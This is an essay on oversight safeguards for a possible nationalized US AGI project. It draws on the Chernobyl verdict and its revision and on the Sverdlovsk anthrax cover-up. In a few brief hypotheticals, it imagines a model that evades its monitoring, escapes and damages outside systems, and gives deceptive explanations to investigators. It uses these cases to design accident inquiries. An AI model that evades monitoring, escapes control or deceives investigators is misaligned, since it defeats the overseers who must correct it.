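# Safeguards a Nationalized AGI Project Would Need Against Soviet-Style Failures

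## What a nationalized AGI project would be, and how its safeguards can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work. A nationalized AGI project would develop AGI in a single program that a government owns or directs. The government could buy out AI companies, compel them by contract, or build its own laboratory. As of December 2026, the United States has not announced such a project. Since 2024, a congressional advisory body, a former OpenAI researcher, and writers on the American left have called for one or predicted one, for different reasons.

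The Soviet Union ran dangerous technology as a secret state enterprise for decades, and both its nuclear reactors and its biological weapons program had fatal accidents. An American project would operate in a country with courts, an elected legislature and a free press, but it is unclear how much those institutions could do about work they may not see.

### The proposals and their critics

The formal call came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. In November 2024 the commission published 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, and the first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. In the passage, which AI policy writer Dean Ball reproduced in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear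 contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military purchasing. Ball found no other mention of AGI in the report, which runs to nearly 800 pages, and he thought the recommendation was meant to test reactions. His larger complaint was about what the commission left out. It did not say who would lead the program, whether the laboratories would merge, who would choose between their rival technical approaches, or whether their many foreign researchers could take part, and it did not mention oversight.

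Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He made the prediction in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that is more a forecast than a proposal. He does not think the project has to be literal nationalization. The laboratories might have roughly the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies, and they would merge into the project more or less voluntarily. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

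Aschenbrenner's reasons are mostly about security and command. He thinks China will steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from any private company, and that no chief executive should control something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. On safety, he thinks regulation is too slow. He imagines a team that wants to delay the next training run by three months because its measurements of a model have become ambiguous, just as intelligence arrives that China has the weights and is racing ahead. A safeguard would have to hold at that moment, and Aschenbrenner leaves the decision whether to delay to a serious chain of command. He admits he is not confident the government would be competent, and that hardly anyone has worked out the checks and balances. He says only briefly what they might be. Congress would probably have to be involved, and because neither Congress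 nor the Vice President knew about the Manhattan Project, he would have the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

The political half of the forecast has not come true yet. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review on a personal website, Dubach found that by May 2026 the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, but he called the verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027–28 or later. The premise about espionage has wider support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a program, describes the leading laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. If that is right, it is an argument for much better security, though better security may not require a government project.

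On the left, the argument starts from ownership. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, written after readers mistook an earlier column for a bailout plan, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes taking the companies from their owners without compensation. He treats this as a matter of sovereignty. He argues that a few untrustworthy men hold a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public cannot see whether their laboratories are building an extinction machine or inflating a stock bubble. But confiscation might not let the public see more. Ackerman himself worries that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State", and a seized laboratory inside that state could easily be harder to see into than a private one.

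Some critics accept a large national program but object to modeling it on the Manhattan Project. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen of the RAND Corporation and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, propose copying the Apollo moon program instead. The two programs cost about the same, some 0.4 percent of national output a year, or $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was military, classified and aimed at a single use, while Apollo was civilian and public and produced technology that spread. Chessen and Martell argue that a secret AGI program would concentrate power, feed public suspicion and provoke a construction race that China, with its record in giant infrastructure projects, might win. They also want to protect models that could cost $100 billion to train from theft, so part of their program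 would be secret too, and they do not say who would check that part.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that sees a rival bidding for a monopoly on superintelligence will sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking data centers. They expect a standoff in which each side can cripple the other's attempts. Their argument depends on rivals being able to detect the project in time, which is open to doubt. If the prediction of sabotage is right, however, the managers of a national project would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and that secrecy would also hide whatever went wrong inside.

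In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships. He says both replace competition with officials' decisions about which firms and technical solutions deserve support. He would deal with the dangers through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. His objection has force against a permanent state monopoly, but less against Aschenbrenner, who expects private civilian uses to flourish once the dangerous period has passed.

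### What the government has actually set up

The existing plan closest to the commission's program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025 with *Executive Order 14363* (2025). The order opens with a comparison to the Manhattan Project, but its content is more modest. It directs the Secretary of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models into one platform and use it on at least twenty scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) note in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority. Congress had separately given the Energy Department $150 million for AI models, they add, which is far less than the hundred billion in Chessen and Martell's comparison. The platform must follow classification rules, outside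 users must pass strict vetting, and the Secretary must report to the President once a year through two White House officials. The order lists six subjects for that report, including research results and partnerships, but not accidents or safety.

Thierer cites press reports from mid-2026 that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary discussions with firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic about the government acquiring shares or sharing in profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for a 50 percent public stake in the large AI companies.

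On October 4, 2026, a few days after six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on policing themselves, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". His administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The Force is a committee, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not function as an AI research laboratory. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and the Force reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

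The Force's legal basis looks weak. The President created it with a social media post, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) treats it as separate from the two executive orders he signed on September 29. Representative Lori Trahan complained to CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force did adopt a charter on October 15. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that this gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, so the report is due in mid-February 2027.

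Trump named no powers for the Super Intelligence Force when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Its charter gives it a broad mandate to study and recommend, and lets Wiles extend its life or hand its functions to another agency, as the Croatian outlet N1 relayed from *Politico*. One question on its list is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. Meanwhile, the Force has told them to report incidents, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". It is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which works with Clayton's and can draw on prosecutors. However, National Law Review's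 *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its mission as punishing misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, not inspecting how anyone builds it.

None of these is a nationalized AGI project. The Genesis Mission applies AI to science and leaves the companies in private hands. The talks about shares had not led to an announced deal with a laboratory when Thierer wrote, and the Force writes a report.

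### Legal routes to a national project

The mildest route is an ordinary contract, in which the government pays a company to develop AGI under conditions such as guarded sites and staff with security clearances. A company that dislikes the conditions can decline. Aschenbrenner has this relationship in mind, and the commission wanted new money and authority for it.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, largely removes a company's option to decline. The government can place a rated order, which a company must generally accept and fill ahead of its other customers. According to Ball, a DX rating for AI would put the government first in line for every AI chip that Nvidia sells, for data-center capacity and for the models themselves. The company is still paid and keeps its property. The act also gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when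 they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. That could matter a good deal for a "voluntary" merger of efforts, since Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow down.

Ackerman says the government could use the same act to confiscate property, but he seems to be wrong. The original act let the President requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The year before, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Seizure without payment would need a new statute, which courts would probably strike down.

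The remaining option is for the government to buy all or part of a company with money from Congress. A minority stake brings income and some votes but not control over research, so "soft" nationalization in Thierer's sense need not produce a national project.

The choice of route also determines who can oversee the project. A company under contract keeps its board and remains subject to state law, and several states now require AI developers to report critical incidents or publish safety plans. States cannot regulate a federal laboratory directly, so if the government took the work in-house, those requirements would no longer apply, and inspectors general and congressional committees would have to provide that oversight instead.

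### Classification, compartments and research that is secret from birth

Classification legally restricts information to people with a clearance and a need to know. Under Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, an authorized official must decide that disclosure could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The information must also belong to the government, or come from work done for it or under its control. Most of what private AI laboratories discover today therefore falls outside the system, but the same discovery made under a government contract could be classified within a day.

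A compartment further restricts access to classified information. Only people on a program's list, whom officials have "read in", may know its content, and sometimes that it exists. Under the order, only a handful of officials may create such special programs. They include the Secretary of Energy, who runs the Genesis Mission, and the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Aschenbrenner expects the project's researchers to work in a SCIF, a facility built for compartmented information, under extreme vetting and constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. Compartments limit what one spy can steal, but they may also prevent an engineer who knows of a fault from describing it to a colleague whose system shares it.

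The 2009 order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. This is a good rule, but only people who hold clearances are in a position to notice when officials break it.

Nuclear weapons data are subject to stricter rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel is "Restricted Data" as soon as anyone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it, and it stays secret until the government releases it. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order blocking *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together largely from open sources. The order lasted about six months, until similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case.

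AI has no born-secret law, which would classify information from the moment it is created. Congress could write one, and a national project would give it a reason to, because algorithmic insights are small, valuable and easy to leak. But AI research that warns of a danger often also explains how to produce it. For example, a researcher who shows that a certain training method teaches models to deceive their overseers has also shown how to train a deceptive model. Under a born-secret law, that finding would be classified before anybody had read it, even if the researcher worked at a university and had never dealt with the government. Officials can lock up a model's weights without hiding the fact that the model misbehaved, so the strong case for guarding weights does not apply to accident reports.

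### The Soviet failures and the four tests

The Soviet state failed in four recurring ways. It kept warnings from the people who needed them, such as the operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, who did not know that breaking one of their operating rules could make the emergency shutdown dangerous. It had no regulator independent of the organizations that built and ran the reactors, with the power to inspect them and force them to change or stop. It blamed subordinates. After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, a court sent plant staff to labor camps, although the reactor's design played a large part in the disaster. It also concealed accidents, as when it attributed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk to tainted meat.

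A safeguard against Soviet-style failures can be tested by asking whether the people responsible for it have access to the secret work, can report outside the chain of command, are protected from retaliation by those they oversee, and can stop the work. Suppose an engineer in a secret AGI laboratory finds in the logs that a model has learned to evade its monitoring, and the project has a safety office for such cases. If nobody in the office has access to the compartment that holds the logs, the engineer is not allowed even to describe the problem to them. If the office has access but reports only to the project's director, its warning goes to the person with the most to lose from a delay. The director may also be able to dismiss the head of the office or, more quietly, have the staff's clearances withdrawn. And if the office can only advise, the training run continues while people discuss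 its findings.

Clayton's Force was not designed to oversee a secret laboratory, and its only strength in that role would be access to secret work, because Clayton's other office gives him access to most compartments. The Force reports to the President, who can dismiss Clayton at will, and to the President's chief of staff, Wiles, who can move its functions elsewhere. Nothing made public gives it the power to halt a training run. A more independent overseer would have more trouble getting access. It would normally need clearances to see secret work, and the executive branch, which would also run the project, grants and revokes them. Members of Congress and federal judges need no clearance, but they still depend on the agencies to tell them that a compartment exists.

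## How the Chernobyl operators were blamed, and how the verdict was revised

Early on April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. The staff were checking whether a turbine, still spinning after they had cut off its steam, could power the cooling pumps until the backup diesel generators started.

On July 3, ten weeks after the explosion, the Politburo, the Communist Party committee that in practice governed the Soviet Union, met in secret to hear its investigators' findings. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government commission, blamed the plant's staff for crude violations of procedure and said the reactor's design had serious flaws. According to the working notes in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986), he called these causes "not equivalent" and put the staff's mistakes first. But he also called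 reactors of this type, the RBMK, "potentially dangerous". *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) concludes that the leadership knew by then that the design was at fault. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), written by an aide to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, records Gorbachev complaining that a deputy minister named Meshkov still called the reactor reliable. Meshkov worked for the secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons program and had designed the RBMK.

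The public heard about only one of the two causes. On July 19 the Politburo announced that gross negligence had caused the disaster, that it had fired four officials and that those responsible would stand trial (*Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). The four included Meshkov, who was on the designers' side, but he lost only his job, while the plant's managers would soon be imprisoned.

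### The Soviet account in Vienna

From August 25 to 29, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, held a review meeting in Vienna, and the Soviet delegation brought a 382-page report to it. The delegation's leader, Valery Legasov, came from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which was the reactor's scientific supervisor. Before the meeting he gave reporters a list of the operators' errors, which the Los Angeles Times (1986) printed. They had run the reactor far below the planned power, started two extra pumps, disconnected gauges, turned off the automatic shutdown system and shut off the emergency cooling. He said that shutting off the cooling violated "the most sacred rule". The designers had never imagined anyone would do all this together. When a reporter asked whether the staff deserved all the blame, Legasov replied, "Is this the human factor or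 a design error?"

The Soviet report implicitly conceded that the reactor's design was partly at fault. Analysts who had read it pointed out, in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, that it listed planned changes to the other RBMK reactors, including longer control rods and richer fuel, which would have made no sense if the design were sound. But the delegation left out a defect in the control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow the nuclear reaction. The rods had graphite sections that pushed water out of the bottom of the core as they came down. Water slows the reaction in an RBMK more than graphite does, so when operators had pulled out nearly all the rods, pressing the emergency shutdown button could briefly raise the power.

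Experts at the Kurchatov Institute already suspected this. Nikolai Shteynberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later led the reinvestigation, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that in May and June 1986 they had examined thirteen possible scenarios for the explosion and accepted only one, in which the descending rods started the surge. The same institute then prepared Legasov's report, which blamed the operators. Shteynberg says he still does not understand why, and can only assume that the ministry's managers persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

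INSAG, the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, wrote its first account, the *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, within weeks. The IAEA's web page for the report describes it as an "agreed report" that Soviet experts and INSAG members prepared together. In its second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), usually called INSAG-7, the group explained that its members had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to construct alternatives, although they knew that others were possible. They had also lacked the evidence to judge whether the rules that the operators had supposedly broken suited the reactor. INSAG did warn in 1986 that it would be surprising if such a quick report proved correct in every detail, but the verdict against the operators became much better known than the warning.

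### The trial

In July 1987, after a trial of about three weeks in the town of Chernobyl, a court sentenced the plant director, Viktor Bryukhanov, the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, and the deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, to ten years each in a labor camp. Two other plant employees got five and three years, and Yuri Laushkin, an inspector from the state nuclear regulator, got two. Prosecutors dropped the cases against three more employees, including the shift supervisor and the young engineer at the reactor controls, only because they had died.

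No designer was among the defendants. About two months after the sentences, at another IAEA conference in Vienna, Soviet experts publicly acknowledged for the first time that inserting the rods could increase the power. Western analysts had apparently had the idea first. In an RBMK at low power, the reaction speeds up when more of the cooling water turns to steam. But when the analysts used the figures the Soviet delegation had released in 1986, they found it hard to reproduce the published power surge with steam alone, so they looked for another mechanism.

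### The charges, one by one

INSAG published its revision of the 1986 account in November 1992. For each charge against the operators, it helps to ask whether a rule existed, whether the staff broke it, and whether the breach affected the outcome. The 1986 account did not separate these questions.

INSAG-1 said that safety procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts of heat, about a fifth of full power. It based this on oral remarks by Soviet experts in the week after the meeting. INSAG later found no such ban in the design, the regulations or the operating instructions, though it thought there should have been one. Shteynberg's commission, whose report INSAG printed as an annex, found that the procedures required operators to reduce power to 200–300 megawatts after certain faults and set no limit on how long they could run the reactor at that level. The authorities introduced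 the 700-megawatt minimum after the accident.

The staff had run all eight main coolant pumps instead of the usual six. No document prohibited this, and the test program called for it. Some pumps exceeded their permitted flow, but the commission thought that running eight pumps had, if anything, hindered the runaway.

Legasov had claimed that a working emergency cooling system would have limited the damage. INSAG-7 rejects this claim. The chief engineer had the authority to let staff block the system and had done so, and the approved test procedure included blocking it as a step. The commission still counted the complete disconnection as a violation, because another section of the operating procedures required the system to be ready, but it agreed that the disconnection had no effect on the accident. INSAG's remaining criticism was that the reactor ran at half power for about eleven hours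 without a vital safety system, and that this seems to have caused little concern.

Legasov's claim about the automatic shutdown system covered several circuits, known as trips, that stop the reactor when a measurement passes a limit. The operators had blocked the trip that responds when both turbines stop, but the procedures required them to do so at low power. INSAG-1 had said that this trip would have saved the reactor. It would have dropped the same defective rods about 36 seconds earlier, and INSAG now thought this might well have destroyed the reactor at that moment. The operators had not disabled the trip for low water level, but they had failed to switch it to a stricter setting, a technical violation without consequences. They had not touched the trips that respond to the reactor's power.

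The charge about the control rods still stood, but for a different reason. The operating procedures required operators to shut the reactor down if its rod margin, meaning the equivalent number of rods left in the core, fell below fifteen. A calculation after the accident put the figure at eight just before the test. The operators had also been below the limit for several hours the previous morning, and the commission assumed that they had knowingly ignored it, but nobody had told them what the limit was for. They thought it helped them keep the power even across the core, but it also determined how strongly the reactor would surge and whether the emergency shutdown would work. The control room had no gauge for it. A computer about fifty meters away took ten to fifteen minutes to calculate the value, and the operators probably did not know it during the critical part of the test.

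Taken together, the staff had broken several rules, but only the breach of the rod limit had much to do with the explosion.

INSAG still blamed the operators in part. The test program required at least 700 megawatts. Shortly after midnight, power collapsed to about 30 megawatts for reasons the commission could not establish, and the staff pulled out more control rods but raised it only to 200. INSAG said that they "did not stop and think" but changed the test conditions on the spot, and it called this the most reprehensible of their actions. It also criticized them for withdrawing nearly all the rods so far that they could not shut the reactor down quickly, which would have been dangerous even with properly designed rods. Overall, it concluded that the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged" and that design, operation and regulation had all contributed to the accident.

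The operators took the reactor into a dangerous state that night, but another crew could have reached nearly the same state by following the published procedures. This slightly weakens the case against the operators. The commission's report describes how an ordinary automatic power reduction, starting from full power with an acceptable rod margin, could have brought a reactor there in about an hour without any improvisation by the staff. Any attempt to shut the reactor down from there could have repeated the accident.

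### How the regulator reopened the case

The correction began inside the Soviet nuclear regulator, a weak body before 1986 that afterwards recruited engineers with experience of the cleanup. One of its inspectors, Alexander Yadrikhinsky, concluded in 1989 that the designers had flagrantly violated nuclear safety rules, and singled out the defective rods. The same year, Shteynberg told the regulator's chairman, Vadim Malyshev, that foreign specialists had found errors in the Vienna account, and that engineers had modified every RBMK reactor in ways that did not fit the claim that careless operators were to blame.

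Shteynberg argued that the regulator was obliged to investigate the accident itself, even several years late. Malyshev agreed, but warned him that the political consequences could be serious and that a commission should rely only on verified information. He set one up in February 1990, with Shteynberg as chairman.

The reactor's design institute and the Kurchatov Institute both refused to give the commission the data the plant's instruments had recorded, and the commission could not see the operating logs. Both institutes worked under the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which Shteynberg says had absolute immunity from outside oversight. But the criminal investigators had gathered the same material for the trial. The deputy chairman of the Supreme Court let the commission work and make copies in the separate room where the court stored the papers, which were still contaminated with radioactive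 dust. The commission also had the recordings from the plant's computer, which engineers had deciphered on an identical machine at another RBMK plant, in Smolensk. This evidence, which had helped convict the operators, helped clear them of several charges.

The commission got a lot of help from people inside the ministry, even though the ministry's institutes had refused to cooperate. Shteynberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry's specialists produced "the lion's share" of the critical studies, some of them at his request. A reactor design bureau calculated that the pumps had worked normally until the surge, and experts at a physics institute in Obninsk reviewed the draft. Georgiy Kopchinsky, who headed the atomic energy department of the Council of Ministers, could not openly support the work, but he asked managers not to obstruct it.

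The commission had a conflict of interest, since Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl and the regulator had approved the reactor's design in the 1970s. The commission acknowledged that the regulator was among the bodies that had let a noncompliant design through. INSAG sensibly addressed the risk of bias by printing the commission's report alongside a second Soviet report, written by a group that included the design institute and the Kurchatov Institute. Shteynberg says the two reports do not differ in principle.

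Circumstances also unusually favored the revision. In 1990 the Soviet state was losing control of information, and by the time INSAG-7 appeared the state no longer existed. Had it kept that control, Malyshev might have given a different answer, and the two institutes' refusal might have ended the matter.

### Dyatlov's objection

Dyatlov, who had run the test, thought that INSAG had corrected too little. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), he argued that its experts felt bound by their first report and had accused people of violating documents that they had never seen. He had received a radiation dose of around 600 rem, which is often fatal, before going to prison in December 1986. The authorities released him on health grounds in October 1990.

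Dyatlov says he chose 700 megawatts when he drew up the program because the crew would first test safety valves that needed a lot of steam, not for reasons of reactor safety. After the power collapsed, he settled for 200 because it was enough for the test and the regulations allowed it. He accepts that the rod margin fell seven rods below the limit, but calculates that this added 0.14 percentage points to a steam effect of 2.5 to 3 percent that the designers had built in. His most basic complaint is that INSAG said the emergency shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", when he says it was simply the cause. By his account, the staff calmly pressed the button to shut down the reactor after finishing the work, and the shutdown system blew it up.

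Dyatlov had an obvious interest in defending himself, but much of his defense holds up. Shteynberg's commission agrees with him about the pumps and the low power, and Shteynberg now says that the operator pressed the button because the test was over. The calculation about the rods is weaker because it covers only the steam effect. It leaves out that pulling the rods out also put them in the positions from which the shutdown system was most dangerous. Dyatlov also does not really answer INSAG's complaint about procedure. He had written the program and changed it himself during the night, and no one independent analyzed the new conditions. The regulations allowed 200 megawatts in general, but that does not make it a good decision in that situation.

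### Rules for an accident inquiry in a secret AI project

If a model in a secret AGI laboratory escaped its monitoring and damaged outside systems, the project's director could blame the engineer on shift, the company that trained the model, or the model itself. The people best placed to check that story would be the director's own employees. The Soviet correction of the Chernobyl verdict depended on surviving records, a body with a duty to investigate, and a way to proceed without the institutes that refused to cooperate. A secret project might not have any of these, so the law would have to require all three before an accident happened.

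First, the project should copy its training logs, monitoring alerts, records of the model's actions and written approvals to a custodian outside its chain of command as it creates them. The Chernobyl data survived because prosecutors happened to take them from the industry, and an AI project can delete its logs in seconds. The custodian should also hold the rules in force on each date, because part of the case against the Chernobyl operators rested on a rule that did not exist at the time. Investigators would also need the model's weights to run it again under the same conditions. The project's security staff would reasonably object that an extra copy gives spies another target, so the custodian would have to guard the weights as strictly as the project does and report to a different authority.

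Second, the law should require a named body to investigate whenever a defined event occurs, even if neither the project nor the President asks. The same body should have to reopen the case when new evidence contradicts its findings, since INSAG's first verdict stood for six years. The investigators should not belong to the office that approved the training run. Shteynberg's commission could criticize its own regulator partly because new people had joined the regulator since the accident.

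The third requirement is a way for investigators to get evidence that officials refuse to release. In an American project, officials would probably cite classification rules and say that nobody on the inquiry has access to the compartment. So the investigators should be cleared before any accident, with standing access to every compartment in the project. If managers still withhold something, a judge should be able to order the custodian to release its copy within days. Otherwise the inquiry would depend on a sympathetic official, as Shteynberg's depended on the deputy chairman of a court.

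An engineer who knows why the model behaved as it did should be able to tell the investigators without a manager's permission and without losing their job or clearance. The inquiry would also need a second team, with security clearance, to repeat the project's calculations. Foreign analysts could test the Soviet account because the delegation had published some of the reactor's data in Vienna, but nobody outside a secret AI project would have comparable data.

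For every accusation against a person, investigators should ask whether a rule existed, whether the person broke it, and whether breaking it mattered. If an engineer raised a model's permissions during a run, for example, they should find out whether anybody had written down a limit, whether the engineer knew what it protected against, and whether the model would have escaped anyway. Prosecutors should wait for the answers unless there is evidence of sabotage or deliberate concealment. The Soviet court sentenced six people before the delegates had publicly admitted that the shutdown system could raise the reactor's power.

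One Soviet ministry designed the RBMK and another ran the plant, and Shteynberg's commission complained that nobody bore full responsibility for safety. A nationalized AGI project could easily reproduce this if a contractor trained the model and government staff operated it in a secure facility. An accident inquiry would need authority over the contractor, the government staff, and the officials who set the deadlines.

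After an accident, blaming the model may be the most tempting option, because a model cannot contest the blame in court or in print. The model may also be partly at fault, just as the Chernobyl operators made serious mistakes. But investigators would need to know who gave the model its access, what earlier tests had shown, and why the monitoring failed. They should not rely on the model's own explanation, which could be wrong or deceptive, and the project should not be allowed to delete or retrain the only copy before they have finished.

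Finally, the inquiry should ask for a list of everything the project changed after the accident. Soviet engineers began modifying the RBMK reactors in May and June 1986, while the government was preparing to blame the operators, and this mismatch helped make Shteynberg suspicious. If a laboratory says that a careless employee caused an incident and then quietly rebuilds its containment system, investigators have good reason to reexamine the cause.

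## Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak: a program that officially did not exist

The Soviet government hid a great deal about Chernobyl, but it never denied that the reactor existed, so Shteynberg's commission could at least ask for its data. Nobody could ask for data about the Soviet biological weapons program, because the government denied for twenty years that it had one. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the states with special responsibility for it, along with the United States and Britain. At about the same time, it began building what became by far the largest germ warfare program in the world.

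### A civilian agency and a military program

Soviet biologists wanted to catch up with Western genetic engineering, and the armed forces had money. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits much of the program's expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and persuaded its members that the new techniques could produce deadlier germs. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party's Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure the remark is genuine, but several of the program's scientists told him and a co-author that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons.

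The result was Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that passed as part of the civilian medical industry but reported to a directorate of the Defense Ministry. Zilinskas dates the top-secret order creating it to 1971. *The Trilateral Agreement*, by the British microbiologist David C. Kelly (2002), puts its founding in 1973.

The Defense Ministry also ran its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, which were older than Biopreparat and even harder for outsiders to learn about. The one in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, occupied a military estate called Compound 19. Officially it studied military hygiene, but its main job was to mass-produce germs for weapons. The 1979 anthrax leak came from this institute, not from Biopreparat.

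Zilinskas says the program had a higher classification than the nuclear program because it was illegal. Staff needed a special clearance, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the main decisions. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the Americans were secretly doing the same work. Some scientists thought these briefings were crude but had little way to check the claim. Political leaders did not supervise the program closely. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, left military matters to the Defense Ministry, and one Soviet analyst recalled "essentially no political oversight" of decisions about new weapons.

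### The outbreak and the story about meat

On April 2, 1979, a cloud of anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19 and drifted over the south of the city. Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The first people fell ill on April 4, and those who died typically did so about three days after their first symptoms. Laboratory tests did not confirm anthrax until April 11. By then at least twenty people had died, according to the case table in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994).

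Anthrax spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease. At least 27 of the people who died fell ill on April 12 or later, so they were apparently still healthy when doctors identified the disease. Giving antibiotics to everyone who was downwind on April 2 might have saved some of them, but only someone who knew about the leak could have said who had been downwind.

Officials told the public that the danger was meat. Newspapers and posters warned against uninspected meat and sick animals, and officials seized and burned such meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. Medical teams disinfected patients' kitchens and gave antibiotics to their households, although anthrax does not spread from person to person. The patients' coworkers probably needed the drugs more, since eighteen of the known patients worked at one ceramics factory.

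Some of the response did help the right people. From mid-April, clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people in the district where most patients lived and worked, and about 80 percent took at least one dose. Fire brigades also washed buildings and trees, which seems inconsistent with the official explanation that contaminated meat caused the outbreak. It is unclear how much the local doctors knew.

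At least one senior health official probably knew more than they did. The regional commission that took over the response included the Soviet deputy minister of health, Pyotr Burgasov. According to Zilinskas, Burgasov was a military microbiologist who had once worked on turning botulinum toxin into a weapon. He later co-wrote the Soviet paper that attributed the epidemic to meat. He was also the country's chief sanitary physician, so the official who should have protected the public from the weapons program had once worked in it.

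The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records.

### How American experts divided

Unlike Chernobyl's fallout, which set off alarms in Sweden, the anthrax spores released at Sverdlovsk set off none abroad. The first public report came six months later, in a small Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the defense minister had visited the city. By about 1980 the CIA called the evidence for a leak circumstantial but "compelling".

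The analysts thought inhaled anthrax killed soon after exposure, so they struggled to explain why people had kept dying for nearly two months. They assumed that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the spores. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence at the CIA's request and was not convinced. He doubted the CIA's sources because there was no evidence of intestinal anthrax, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. He probably became more doubtful when he and other scientists later discredited another American accusation, that Soviet allies had used a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia.

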